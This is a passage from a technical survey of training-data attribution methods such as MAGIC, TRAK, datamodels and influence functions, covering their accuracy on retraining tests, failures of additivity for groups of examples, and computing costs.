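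Some of SOURCE's advantage over influence functions may come from damping rather than from following the training run. Bae and colleagues gave influence functions a damping of only 10⁻⁸, while SOURCE has a sensible amount built in. They found that SOURCE could be effective even with a single segment, and that using three typically raised the LDS further. The two-stage test is better evidence for segments, because influence functions can't account for which stage an example belongs to, whatever the damping.

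### MAGIC: the exact slope of one run

MAGIC differentiates through training without these approximations. It computes a metagradient, which is the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. Ilyas and Engstrom use the weights on the training examples as that choice, so the metagradient contains the derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight. These derivatives are the exact influence function, even if training has not converged.

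The calculation runs backwards from the end of training. For plain gradient descent, with the losses in each batch added together, it works as follows:

1. Compute Δ_T, the gradient of the model output with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one step, to step t, and load its parameters and its batch. Add −η gᵢᵀΔₜ₊₁ to the score of each example i in the batch.
3. Compute Δₜ = (I − ηHₜ)Δₜ₊₁.
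4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the start of training.

In the two-step run, Δ₂ is 1, so B's slope is 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 2.5. Then Δ₁ is (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5, so A's slope is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. These match the slopes found earlier.

The second step of the procedure is like TracIn, but uses Δ in place of the query's gradient. Δ measures how a small change at that point in training would affect the final output, so it accounts for how that change affects every later step. With an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, Δ covers changes to those averages as well as to the parameters.

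One backward pass gives the scores of all training examples for a single query. Each further query needs its own pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as a training run.

### Recomputing what is too big to store

The backward pass uses the training states in reverse order, and a long run produces too many to store. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary automatic differentiation, which saves every intermediate result, would need terabytes of storage even for MNIST. Saving only the parameters and optimiser averages at each step takes less storage, but still too much for a large model.

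Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recreates the rest by rerunning parts of training. Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 run, for example, has 600 steps. One could divide it into 25 segments of 24 and save the state at the start of each. The backward pass would begin by rerunning the last segment and keeping its 24 states in memory. After differentiating through them, it would delete them and move to the segment before. This stores about 50 states at a time instead of 600, but runs every training step twice.

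For longer runs, REPLAY divides the segments again, so storage and the number of repetitions grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Repeating a segment must produce exactly the same states, so the data order and all other random choices must stay fixed. Engstrom and colleagues report that REPLAY can compute exact metagradients for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

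### Why training has to be smooth

An exact slope is useful only if it still describes the output some distance away, and for standard training it often doesn't. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients were often infinite and generally of no use for improving the training setup. If a tiny change in the data can lead to a very different training result, the output is a jagged function of the data weights, and its slope at one point poorly predicts its value elsewhere.

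In smooth training, doubling a small change in the weights roughly doubles the change in the output. Engstrom and colleagues measure this with three training runs: one on the original data, one with the data shifted by a small amount h in some direction, and one with it shifted by 2h. If the outputs are f₀, f₁ and f₂, the measure is

|f₂ − 2f₁ + f₀| / h²,

which is zero for a straight line and large when the slope changes abruptly. In practice, they used a related measure that compares the directions in which the trained parameters move.

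In tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, training became smoother when the network was wider, its final output was scaled down, or its normalisation layers came before the activation functions instead of after them. The smoothest versions came close to the best accuracy. In the MAGIC experiments, the CIFAR-10 network's output is scaled by 0.04, and the language models use a version of Adam with an extra constant inside a square root to keep the metagradients from blowing up.

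Finding a smooth version of a training procedure can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler fix: train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the initialisation. MAGIC then measures only the influence that data has after that point.

### How closely MAGIC matches retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 score of 0.96 is an LDS averaged over 50 test images, with random 1% subsets of the training data removed and the seed held fixed. The better of TRAK and EK-FAC scored 0.25.

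Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. They trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and measured the loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 1% of the fine-tuning data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the changes in loss.

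The comparison favours MAGIC in one respect, because it uses the single-model target, while TRAK is better suited to the average target.

MAGIC's LDS declines when more training data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, meaning the model's output doesn't change linearly as the data weights move further from 1.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured the decline while developing approximations to MAGIC that need less computation. They retrained on 300 random subsets for each fraction removed and averaged the results over ten seeds for CIFAR-10 and four for a language model. They fine-tuned the 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

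| Experiment | Queries | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.96 | not given |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, Gemma-2B fine-tuning | 32 | 0.97 | not given |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Chen and colleagues, TinyStories fine-tuning | 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The CIFAR-10 result at 1% is lower than the original but still far above what the approximate methods achieve. Chen and colleagues trained a different version of the network for 2,000 steps instead of 600, which may explain the difference. In a larger set of 1,000 test images, the quarter with the smallest metagradients had an LDS of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the rest, so the high average doesn't depend on a few easy queries. Ilyas is an author of both papers, so the result from Chen and colleagues isn't an independent replication.

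At 5%, a correlation of 0.778 means the predictions account for only about 60% of the variation in the loss. The TinyStories scores do not decline this way. The TinyStories model was fine-tuned for just 256 steps with a very small step size, so its parameters probably moved too little for the curvature to matter. Quirke and colleagues' LDS of 0.98 for MAGIC was also for fine-tuning. The evidence for near-perfect prediction is therefore strongest for short fine-tuning runs and weaker for training from scratch.

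### Is it "near-optimal"?

Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC "near-optimal" in their paper's title. They argue that it is in some sense optimal among linear predictors, because its predictions are almost perfect when only a little of the data is missing. This is reasonable for small removals, but for larger ones the slope at full weight may not be the best linear predictor, and a datamodel fitted to enough subsets with that much data removed could do better.

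The removals were also random, so the results, like those of other LDS tests, provide little evidence about the effect of removing all the images that one prediction depends on. Ilyas and Engstrom did not test such removals, and the curvature that lowers MAGIC's score at 5% could matter more when the removed examples all affect the same prediction.

If a developer has to change the network or the optimiser to make training smooth enough for usable metagradients, the scores apply to the changed procedure. They apply to an existing model only if its original training was already smooth enough and the developer can reproduce it exactly.

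Finally, high accuracy for one fixed seed doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for a training run with a different seed. Ilyas and Engstrom argue, as noted earlier, that averaging near-perfect predictions over several seeds would predict the average target. They did not test this, and each seed requires its own training run and a backward pass for every query.

An experiment by Engstrom and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that metagradients carry over between seeds. They used metagradients to alter a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images so that networks trained on the data would perform badly. In each round, they trained a network from a new initialisation with reshuffled data, computed the metagradient and adjusted the images. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. If the metagradients had been specific to each seed,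 the adjustments would not have built on one another. But the experiment altered images instead of removing them and measured accuracy over the whole test set, so it doesn't show how many seeds an accurate prediction for a single query would need.

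## When the effects of single examples do not add up

Datamodels, influence functions, TRAK and MAGIC all predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the scores of its members:

change in output ≈ −Σ τᵢ, summed over all i in the removed group.

The additivity assumption is that the effect of removing a group of examples equals the sum of the effects of removing each one. It holds exactly only if the model's output is a linear function of the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that when training is not smooth, no additive method can predict well, and nearly all existing methods are additive. Even when training is smooth, the assumption can fail badly for the groups people most want to remove, such as one artist's work, because the examples in them tend to be similar.

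The effects of removing single examples can fail to add up even for a model as smooth as a least-squares line. A line through the origin fitted to (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2) has slope θ = 0.929. Removing (2, 3) alone lowers θ by 0.23, and removing (3, 2) alone raises it by 0.47, so the two effects sum to a rise of 0.24. Removing both points leaves only (1, 1) and raises θ to 1, an increase of 0.07.

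| Effect of removing (2, 3) and (3, 2) | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two derivative estimates | +0.005 |
| Sum of the two actual leave-one-out effects | +0.243 |
| Actual effect of removing both | +0.071 |

Adding the two points' exact leave-one-out effects gives an answer more than three times too large, and adding their derivatives gives one fourteen times too small. Both errors come from the curvature. The two points' gradients nearly cancel, leaving a combined gradient of 0.071. The derivatives divide this by the full curvature of 14, but the curvature without the two points is only 1. The leave-one-out effects use curvatures of 10 and 5, which are correct for removing either point alone but not for removing both.

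### Copies and near-copies

If a model needs only one of two copies of a picture to recognise a test image, both leave-one-out effects are zero, but removing both copies makes the model fail.

Partial versions of this are more common. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* gives a formula for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. If the derivative predicts an effect of a for removing one copy of an example, and each copy has leverage h, the Newton estimate for removing k copies is

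k·a / (1 − k·h).

With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09 each, removing one copy has an effect of about 1.1a. Removing all ten has an effect of 100a, but adding up the derivatives predicts only 10a. The denominator is small when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction, so the derivative underestimates the effect of removing some groups far more than others. The paper uses this to construct artificial data on which predicted and actual effects hardly correlate. In another constructed case, the two have opposite signs.

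### Why a linear fit can work on random subsets

Despite these failures, Ilyas and colleagues used a linear function to accurately predict the margins of networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) studied when a linear function can do this. Harmonic analysis splits a complicated function into simple components, as a sound can be split into pure tones. Here the function takes the list of included training examples and returns the model output averaged over seeds. Each example is included independently with probability p.

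Any such function is a constant plus one term for each example, one for each pair, one for each triple and so on. The term for a set S is

c_S · Π (xᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p)), multiplied over all i in S,

where xᵢ is 1 if example i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Over random subsets these terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients c_S.

The best linear datamodel keeps only the constant and the single-example terms. Its weight for example i is the average effect of adding i to a random subset. Its expected squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients for pairs and larger sets. With p = 0.5, each of the two copies gets a weight of 0.5, and the pair term accounts for a third of the variance.

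So a linear fit works if the terms for pairs and larger sets are small. Saunshi and colleagues argue that they should be, because two training sets with many examples in common ought to produce models that behave similarly on a test image. Let ρ be the correlation between two random subsets, and let h be the average product of their outputs, divided by the average squared output. They show that the share of the squared output that a linear function misses is at most

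(1 − h) / (1 − ρ²).

This is weaker support for linearity than it seems, because the average squared output includes the constant. For a perfectly linear output that averages zero, h equals ρ and the bound is 1/(1 + ρ), which is at least a half. The theorem can therefore show that an output barely varies, but not that a linear function explains most of the variation.

Saunshi and colleagues also measured h at several values of ρ, which let them estimate the constant and the single-example terms separately without fitting a datamodel. For each value of ρ, they trained 12,000 networks on random halves of a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated share missed by the best linear function was below 10%. But the total includes the constant, so a margin that averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1 would give a share below 2% even if no linear function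 explained any of the variation. That may be why the fit looked worst for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. The held-out predictions of Ilyas and colleagues are better evidence of linearity, since the linear relationship also held within single images.

A good fit on random subsets is also weak evidence that a datamodel can predict the effect of removing a chosen group. The gap between the group's average effect and the additive prediction can be as large as (1 − p)^(−k/2) times the datamodel's typical error, where k is the size of the group and p is the fraction of the training data in each random subset. For 20 examples and p = 0.5, this factor is about 1,000. A random half leaves out all 20 examples only about once in a million draws, so a datamodel can be very wrong about that case and still have a small average error.

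Saunshi and colleagues consider a hypothetical model that classifies a test image correctly whenever at least 6 of 11 related training images are present. In random subsets containing 90% of the training data, adding one of these images rarely changes the result, so a datamodel fitted to such subsets gives each image a weight of about 0.0015. It therefore predicts that removing six of them will lower accuracy by about 0.009, but accuracy actually falls from almost 1 to 0.

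Effects can add up better for some choices of output than for others. If the probability of the correct class is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the share of related images present, its log-odds are exactly linear in that share, so the effects add up. This supports using margins or log-odds instead of probabilities, as Ilyas and colleagues and Park and colleagues did. But the example assumes the logistic shape, so it doesn't show that effects add up in the log-odds of real networks.

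### A fitted slope and a derivative are different approximations

A datamodel fitted to 50% subsets and a derivative taken at the full dataset are both linear approximations of the model's output, but they apply to different training sets. The datamodel averages over training sets that lack half of the data, while the derivative describes how the output changes when the weights on training examples move slightly away from 1. The two can therefore assign different effects to the same example even with no estimation error.

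Suppose the model's output for a query depends on two large groups of training images, A and B. Keeping a share s of group A contributes 1 − (1 − s)² to the output, so the last few images add almost nothing. Keeping a share s of group B contributes s/2. At the full dataset, the slope is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. A random half of the dataset keeps about half of each group, where the slope is 1 for A and still 0.5 for B.

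| Images removed | Actual fall in output | Derivative at the full dataset | Datamodel at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of A | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1% of B | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| All of A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The derivative correctly ranks B above A for small removals, and the datamodel correctly ranks A above B for large ones. The datamodel predicts the effect of removing all of A exactly only because the curve is quadratic, so its slope at the midpoint equals its average slope. With a different curve, both estimates would be wrong.

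MAGIC and a datamodel can therefore disagree without either being wrong. An LDS test with 50% subsets suits the datamodel's approximation, while a test with 1% removals suits MAGIC's, which becomes less accurate on CIFAR-10 as more data is removed.

Datamodels fitted to different subset sizes can disagree when the effects of single examples do not add up. Ilyas and colleagues found that the best subset size depended on the kind of removal being predicted. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers one subset size at a time, and that an arbitrary function could behave very differently on subsets containing 50% and 60% of the training data. They expect trained networks to change little over that range, but have no proof.

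### Tests on groups of related examples

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* looked for groups on which the additive estimate would fail. For each of five datasets, it trained a logistic regression (or its multi-class version) and removed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups shared a feature value or a class, some were clusters of similar inputs or gradients, and others had large estimated influence on the same test example.

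The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99, even though the predictions were often far too small. Part of this agreement probably comes from the hundredfold range in group sizes, since larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. Agreement varied for groups that arose naturally. In a dataset of texts about chemicals and diseases, labelled by simple rules, the correlation was 1 when each group contained everything one rule had labelled. In a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on genre, when each group contained one worker's contributions.

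A Newton step that subtracts the whole group's curvature was much more accurate than the additive estimate. It requires inverting a new matrix for each group. The tests covered only convex models, for which training has a single best solution.

In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) included neural networks in their tests. They built groups of similar examples, retrained from scratch without each group and measured the change in average test loss. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between the changes predicted by ordinary influence functions and the measured changes ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as influence functions.

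Their correction adds a term for the curvature of the loss they want to predict. Let u be the sum of H⁻¹gᵢ over the group, which is the estimated movement of the parameters. The predicted change is

∇φᵀu + ½ uᵀH_φu,

where H_φ is the Hessian of the predicted loss φ. The extra term is a sum over pairs of removed examples. If ten examples move the parameters in the same way, the first term is ten times as large as for one example and the second is a hundred times as large. The correction had the highest correlation in all six settings, with gains of up to 0.67 over ordinary influence functions.

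It can't fix every failure of additivity, because it still adds up the parameter movements. In the three-point example, the output is θ itself, which has no curvature, so the extra term is zero and the prediction stays at 0.005. Heo and colleagues also tested an older second-order correction to the parameter movement and found it unstable.

Overlap between examples also matters when adding data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the best individual influence scores gave an average test score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for a random choice. Adding the pairwise term, which penalises examples similar to those already chosen, raised the average to 66.9. This is good evidence that the examples with the best individual scores can make a poor group, although the experiment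 didn't check predicted effects against actual ones.

Another problem with the three-point example is that the derivative estimates, −0.163 and +0.168, almost cancel. A sum near zero can mean either that no member of the group matters or that large effects offset each other. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the scores within a group differ by taking half their variance. Groups with more variance tended to have larger errors in the additive estimate.

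They then split each group into two clusters and gave each cluster's estimated parameter movement its own multiplier. The multipliers come from a quadratic approximation that accounts for the curvature lost with the removed examples. With a single cluster, this method would solve the three-point example exactly by multiplying the derivative's answer by 14. With two clusters, the share of variation the predictions explained (R²) rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 with 1% removed.

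These numbers measure how well Choi and colleagues' predictions agree with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retraining. That function stays close to the original model and can differ greatly from the result of retraining. The removed groups were also random, so the test doesn't cover groups of closely related examples, for which adding up single-example effects is likely to be least accurate.

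### Finding the most influential group

Sometimes the group isn't known in advance, and the task is to find the k examples whose removal would change an output most. *Most Influential Subset Selection (2024)* describes the usual shortcut of scoring every example with some form of influence function and taking the k highest, which assumes that the examples' effects add up.

The shortcut of picking the examples with the largest individual effects can miss the best group completely. Suppose an output gains 1 if at least one of two copies of an example is present, 0.4 from example C and 0.3 from example D. Removing just one copy has no effect, so the shortcut picks C and D, whose removal lowers the output by 0.7, even though removing both copies would lower it by 1.

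Recalculating the scores after each removal doesn't help here. C is still removed first, and after that each copy still appears to have no effect, while D has an effect of 0.3. *Finding Most Influential Sets (2026)* calls this greedy failure. Choosing one example at a time can't find the best group of a given size if an early choice isn't in any of the best groups of that size.

Ilyas and colleagues flipped CIFAR-10 predictions by removing the images with the highest datamodel weights. Retraining confirmed that the removals were enough for most test images, but not that they were the smallest possible. Because the effects of single images may not add up, a prediction could depend on fewer images than they report.

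### Keeping the higher-order terms

Gunn proposes to drop additivity altogether. Let vᵢ = 1 − wᵢ be the amount of example i that is removed, so the full dataset has every vᵢ equal to 0. If the output is smooth enough, it has a Taylor expansion:

f(v) = f(0) + Σ Tᵢvᵢ + Σ Tᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ + Σ Tᵢⱼₖvᵢvⱼvₖ + …

Additive methods that use derivatives keep only the first sum. The later sums describe how pairs, triples and larger sets of examples act together, and how each example's own effect curves as its weight falls.

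How many terms are needed depends on how quickly they shrink. For removing (2, 3) and (3, 2) together, each term is 13/14 of the one before, so progress is slow:

| Highest order included | Predicted change in θ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.070 |
| Actual | 0.071 |

The larger obstacle is storage. There are nʳ coefficients of order r, so even the pairs are too many for a large training set. Gunn's method estimates the sums it needs without ever computing the individual coefficients:

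1. Assign a random complex number to every training example, and scale the list ψ to length 1.
2. Train the model with removal amounts zψ, where z is a symbol instead of a number. Each parameter becomes a polynomial in z. Discard powers of z above s.
3. Repeat this for k random lists, and store the final polynomials.
4. To answer a question about a query, calculate the model output from the stored polynomials. The result is again a polynomial in z.
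5. For each order r, multiply the coefficient of zʳ by the rth power of the overlap between ψ and the removed group (the sum of the group's entries in ψ, with the signs of their imaginary parts reversed). Scale by the number of distinct products of order r, average over the k lists, and add up the orders.

On average, this gives the correct Taylor sum for the removed group. It needs complex numbers because the square of a real number is never negative, so one example's squared term would leak into the estimate for another. The squares of random complex numbers point in all directions and cancel on average. (The full method divides the k estimates into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, which limits the damage from extreme values.)

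Carrying polynomials through training is a form of forward-mode differentiation. Each run takes roughly s·log s times as much computation, but the stored results can be used for any later query, whereas MAGIC needs a new pass for each one. Like MAGIC, Gunn's method predicts the single-model target.

### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the higher-order coefficients to shrink quickly. Let ‖Tᵣ‖ be the square root of the sum of all squared coefficients of order r. The output is stable with function α if

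‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ for every order r ≥ 1 and every B > 0.

For a removed group of up to d examples, Gunn proves that the prediction error is at most ε·α(4√d), except with probability δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors in 1/ε, preparation takes log(1/δ)/ε² times as much computation as ordinary training and as much storage as that many models. Each prediction takes the same multiple of the computation needed to run the model once and read the list of removed examples.

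Stability has to hold for the particular output and group size. In the three-point example, α(4√2) is infinite because the terms shrink too slowly, so the theorem gives no guarantee about removing the pair. Even when α(4√d) is finite, it may grow quickly for larger groups.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants chosen in Gunn's proof require about 60,000 polynomial training runs, and halving ε roughly quadruples that number. Methods often need fewer runs in practice than such proofs require, but noise sets a more basic limit. In the first-order term, the noise for a group of d examples is about ‖T₁‖√(d/k), while a typical group with effects of mixed sign changes the output by about ‖T₁‖√(d/n). Detecting such a group therefore takes about as many runs (k) as there are training examples (n). The method is better suited to a group with an unusually large share of the total influence, as an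 artist's work might have on an imitation of it.

Gunn tested the idea on microgpt, a minimal language model, trained for 1,000 steps on one name at a time. The activation functions and the optimiser needed small changes to make training smoother. Estimates of ‖Tᵣ‖ fell faster than exponentially as the order r increased to 100, as stability requires.

One experiment removed the 18 names containing the letter "x" and predicted the loss on the name "max". The exact first-order expansion was not accurate enough, but adding higher orders brought the prediction close to the retraining result. With 500 random lists, the estimated expansions of order 2 and 3 also beat the first-order one, although they were noisier. But 500 lists is half the number of names in the training run, a ratio that would be impractical for a large model. Gunn did not measure how stability changes with the size of the model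 or dataset, and a single group and query are not enough to tell how often the predictions would be this good.

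## Computing cost against accuracy

Which method needs the least computation depends on the number of queries. Datamodels and TRAK need most of their computation before any query is chosen, and can then answer thousands of queries with little more. MAGIC needs almost no computation in advance, but each query takes as much as several training runs.

### What each method has to compute

The table gives the computing resources needed for n training examples and q queries, where M is the number of trained models and k is the length of a projected gradient.

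| Method | Models trained | Gradients | Main storage | Cost of one more query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | M, often 100,000 or more | None | M networks, or their outputs on every query | One regression, if the networks were kept |
| TRAK | M, usually 5 to 100 | M × (n + q) | M × n × k numbers | M gradients |
| EK-FAC | 1 | A pass to fit the curvature, then n + q | A few matrices per layer | A new pass over the training data, unless compressed gradients were saved |
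| MAGIC | 3 to 5 runs' worth per query | Included in the runs | A few saved training states | Another 3 to 5 runs' worth |

Park and colleagues measured cost partly by the number of trained models, because they expected training to take most of the time for large models. That is reasonable when training passes over the data many times, as on CIFAR-10, but language models often see each passage only once or not at all. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, counted the operations for that case. For a model with p parameters and n passages of T tokens each, the main costs are

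- 6pTn operations to train on every passage once,
- 6pTn to compute a gradient for every passage, and
- 2kpn to project those gradients.

With their values of T = 2,048 and k = 15,360, projection takes 2.5 times as much computation as the gradients, so attribution takes 3.5 times as much as training for each model in the ensemble. The ratio is much larger if the model trained on only part of the data. Their 125-million-parameter model trained on 1.3 million passages, but scoring all 80 million candidate passages took about 210 times as much computation as training. Methods such as LoGra remove most of the computation for projection but not for the gradients.

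Storage also grows quickly. TRAK's projected gradients contain a billion numbers per network for CIFAR-10. For the 80 million passages, they contain 1.2 trillion numbers per model, which take up about 2.5 terabytes at two bytes each.

### When a datamodel becomes cheaper than MAGIC

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks at 17 seconds each, which took about 1,400 GPU-hours regardless of the number of queries. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC takes 15 minutes on one A100. At 15 minutes per query, MAGIC would take 2,500 GPU-hours for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The two methods use the same GPU time at about 5,700 queries, excluding the time to fit the regressions.

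Their wording doesn't make clear whether the 15 minutes covers the whole calculation for a query or only one training run. If it covers only one run, a query takes 45 to 75 minutes and the break-even point falls to between 1,100 and 1,900 queries.

The comparison is rough because these datamodels predict the average target, MAGIC predicts the single-model target, and the two use different networks and training procedures. Averaging MAGIC over ten seeds to predict the average target would lower the break-even point to about 570 queries.

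TRAK's total computing time falls below MAGIC's after far fewer queries, though the published timings disagree about how many. Park and colleagues took 20 minutes to compute TRAK scores from 20 CIFAR-10 networks. At that rate, 100 networks would take 100 minutes, as long as about seven MAGIC queries. Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were both 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single query, which puts the break-even point at 20 to 100 queries. They may have used larger networks or more checkpoints. On either estimate, MAGIC takes less computing time to investigate one surprising output, while TRAK takes far less to score a whole test set.

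### Measuring many queries in one pass

MAGIC needs only one pass to estimate effects on the average loss over a test set, because the average is a single number that depends on the trained parameters. Chen and colleagues build on this to estimate separate scores for many queries with fewer passes than queries.

The exact scores form an influence matrix, with a row for each query and a column for each training example. MAGIC normally computes one row per backward pass, but the pass can start from any weighted sum of the queries' gradients. Because differentiation is linear, that pass returns the same weighted sum of the rows.

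Suppose three training examples have true scores of (3, 1, 0) for one query and (1, 1, 2) for another. A pass that starts from the sum of the two query gradients returns (4, 2, 2). Chen and colleagues then estimate each query's scores by projecting them onto the measurements, which here means finding the closest multiple of (4, 2, 2). That gives about (2.3, 1.2, 1.2) for the first query and (1.7, 0.8, 0.8) for the second. The second estimate ranks the first training example highest, although the third has the largest true score. A second pass with a different combination of the query gradients would recover both sets of scores exactly.

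Finding the right multiple requires the inner product of each unknown row with the measurement. One extra forward pass through training gives these inner products for every query. It tracks how the final parameters would move if the data weights changed in the direction (4, 2, 2), and the inner product of that movement with a query's gradient equals the one needed for that query's row. Each measurement therefore takes a forward pass as well as a backward one, but the budgets below include only the backward passes.

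Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the combinations:

- **MAGE** uses the leading principal directions of the query gradients, which tend to capture as much of the whole matrix as possible.
- **SPELL** tries to capture an equal share of every row. It needs to know how long the rows are, so it begins with at least ten of MAGE's combinations and then estimates the lengths from the measurements so far.

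They tested both methods on 500 queries, using the CIFAR-10 network and the small TinyStories language model from their tests of MAGIC. The table gives the LDS with 1% of the training data removed and the seed held fixed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | CIFAR-10, 100 passes | TinyStories, 50 passes | TinyStories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.335 | 0.454 | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| MAGE | 0.236 | 0.343 | 0.298 | 0.434 |
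| Random combinations | 0.246 | 0.357 | 0.319 | 0.454 |
| One query per pass | 0.223 | 0.341 | 0.268 | 0.412 |
| Exact metagradients, 500 passes | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the passes, SPELL reaches a little under 40% of the exact score. A better choice of combinations would not help much. Chen and colleagues tried combinations chosen with full knowledge of the row-normalised matrix, and with 50 passes these scored only 0.395 on CIFAR-10 and 0.462 on TinyStories. The rows differ too much for 50 measurements to describe 500 of them well.

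SPELL's score on CIFAR-10 is also not far above the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC, with the same fraction of training data removed and the same target. Chen and colleagues did not run either method on their own networks, so the size of SPELL's advantage is uncertain. At 15 minutes per pass, 50 backward passes take more than 12 hours, not counting the forward passes.

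### Why the best reconstruction does not give the best LDS

MAGE reconstructs the influence matrix much better than SPELL. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL. However, MAGE had a lower LDS than SPELL, and even random combinations had a slightly higher LDS than MAGE.

Reconstruction error sums squared errors over the whole matrix, so queries with large scores dominate it, whereas the LDS does not depend on the size of the scores and counts every query equally. If exact metagradients predict retraining almost perfectly, the LDS for a query is roughly the length of the captured part of its row divided by the row's full length.

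Suppose one row has length 100, another has length 1, and they are perpendicular. There is only enough compute for one pass:

| What the pass measures | Relative reconstruction error | Correlation for the long row | Correlation for the short row | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long row only | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both directions equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The real matrices are even more uneven. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the longest row was more than 100 million times as long as the shortest, and the longest quarter of rows accounted for 99.2% of the total squared length. When a network classifies an image correctly with near certainty, the loss gradient for that image is close to zero, so all the scores in the image's row are tiny.

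With 500 passes for those 1,000 queries, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on the quarter of queries with the longest rows and 0.35 on the quarter with the shortest. SPELL had 0.76 and 0.59 on the same quarters. Exact metagradients do almost as well on the short rows as on the others, so those queries are predictable, but MAGE's combinations don't measure them.

SPELL isn't always the better choice. The loss on a query with a very short row hardly changes whichever examples are removed, and someone looking for outputs that depend heavily on the data may not care about such queries. The length of a query's gradient predicts the length of its row almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on TinyStories), so a user can find out how much row lengths vary across queries before running any passes.

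### Using a small model in place of a large one

Another way to save computation is to calculate the scores on a small model and apply them to a large one. This works only if changes to the data affect both models in similar ways.

Khaddaj and colleagues first tested this with large changes to the data. They trained language models of about 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets, such as Wikipedia, books and web text chosen by selection algorithms, and measured each model's loss on six test sets. The small models' losses generally rose and fell with those of the 760-million-parameter model across the ten datasets. In the main comparison, the small model had 57 million parameters and used 175 times less training compute than the largest. An appendix instead describes a model of 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute. The smallest models, with 370 times less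 compute, still tracked the largest model's losses well on four of the test sets, but less reliably on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, the small models' losses tracked the large model's even though the small models did no better than guessing. Agreement on individual questions varied more, and was high for most HellaSwag questions but lower for many SQuAD ones. This variation matters for attribution because each query is usually a single example.

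Whole datasets differ far more than two random halves of one dataset, so those results don't show that attribution scores carry over. For that, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores from image classifiers of many widths and tested them against retrained copies of the widest:

| Dataset | Smallest network | Largest network | Effect of using smaller networks on the LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.24 million parameters | 181 million | Fell from 0.21 to 0.19 at most |
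| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 million parameters | 714 million | Fell sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller |

Using a network hundreds of times smaller lowers TRAK's LDS by only a tenth, which is a very good tradeoff. But TRAK's score was already low, and when most of the error comes from TRAK and from seed noise, the extra error from using a smaller network is hard to see. A method that scored 0.9 on the large network could lose much more, and Khaddaj and colleagues caution that better estimators may behave differently.

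They also retrained models after a few larger removals. For four CIFAR-10 test images, they removed training images in several ways, including up to 10% of the data at random and up to 75% of the images in the same class. The average margins of a small network and one with 64 times as many parameters had a nearly linear relationship. This supports the idea that similar data matters to both networks, at least for image classifiers with the same basic design.

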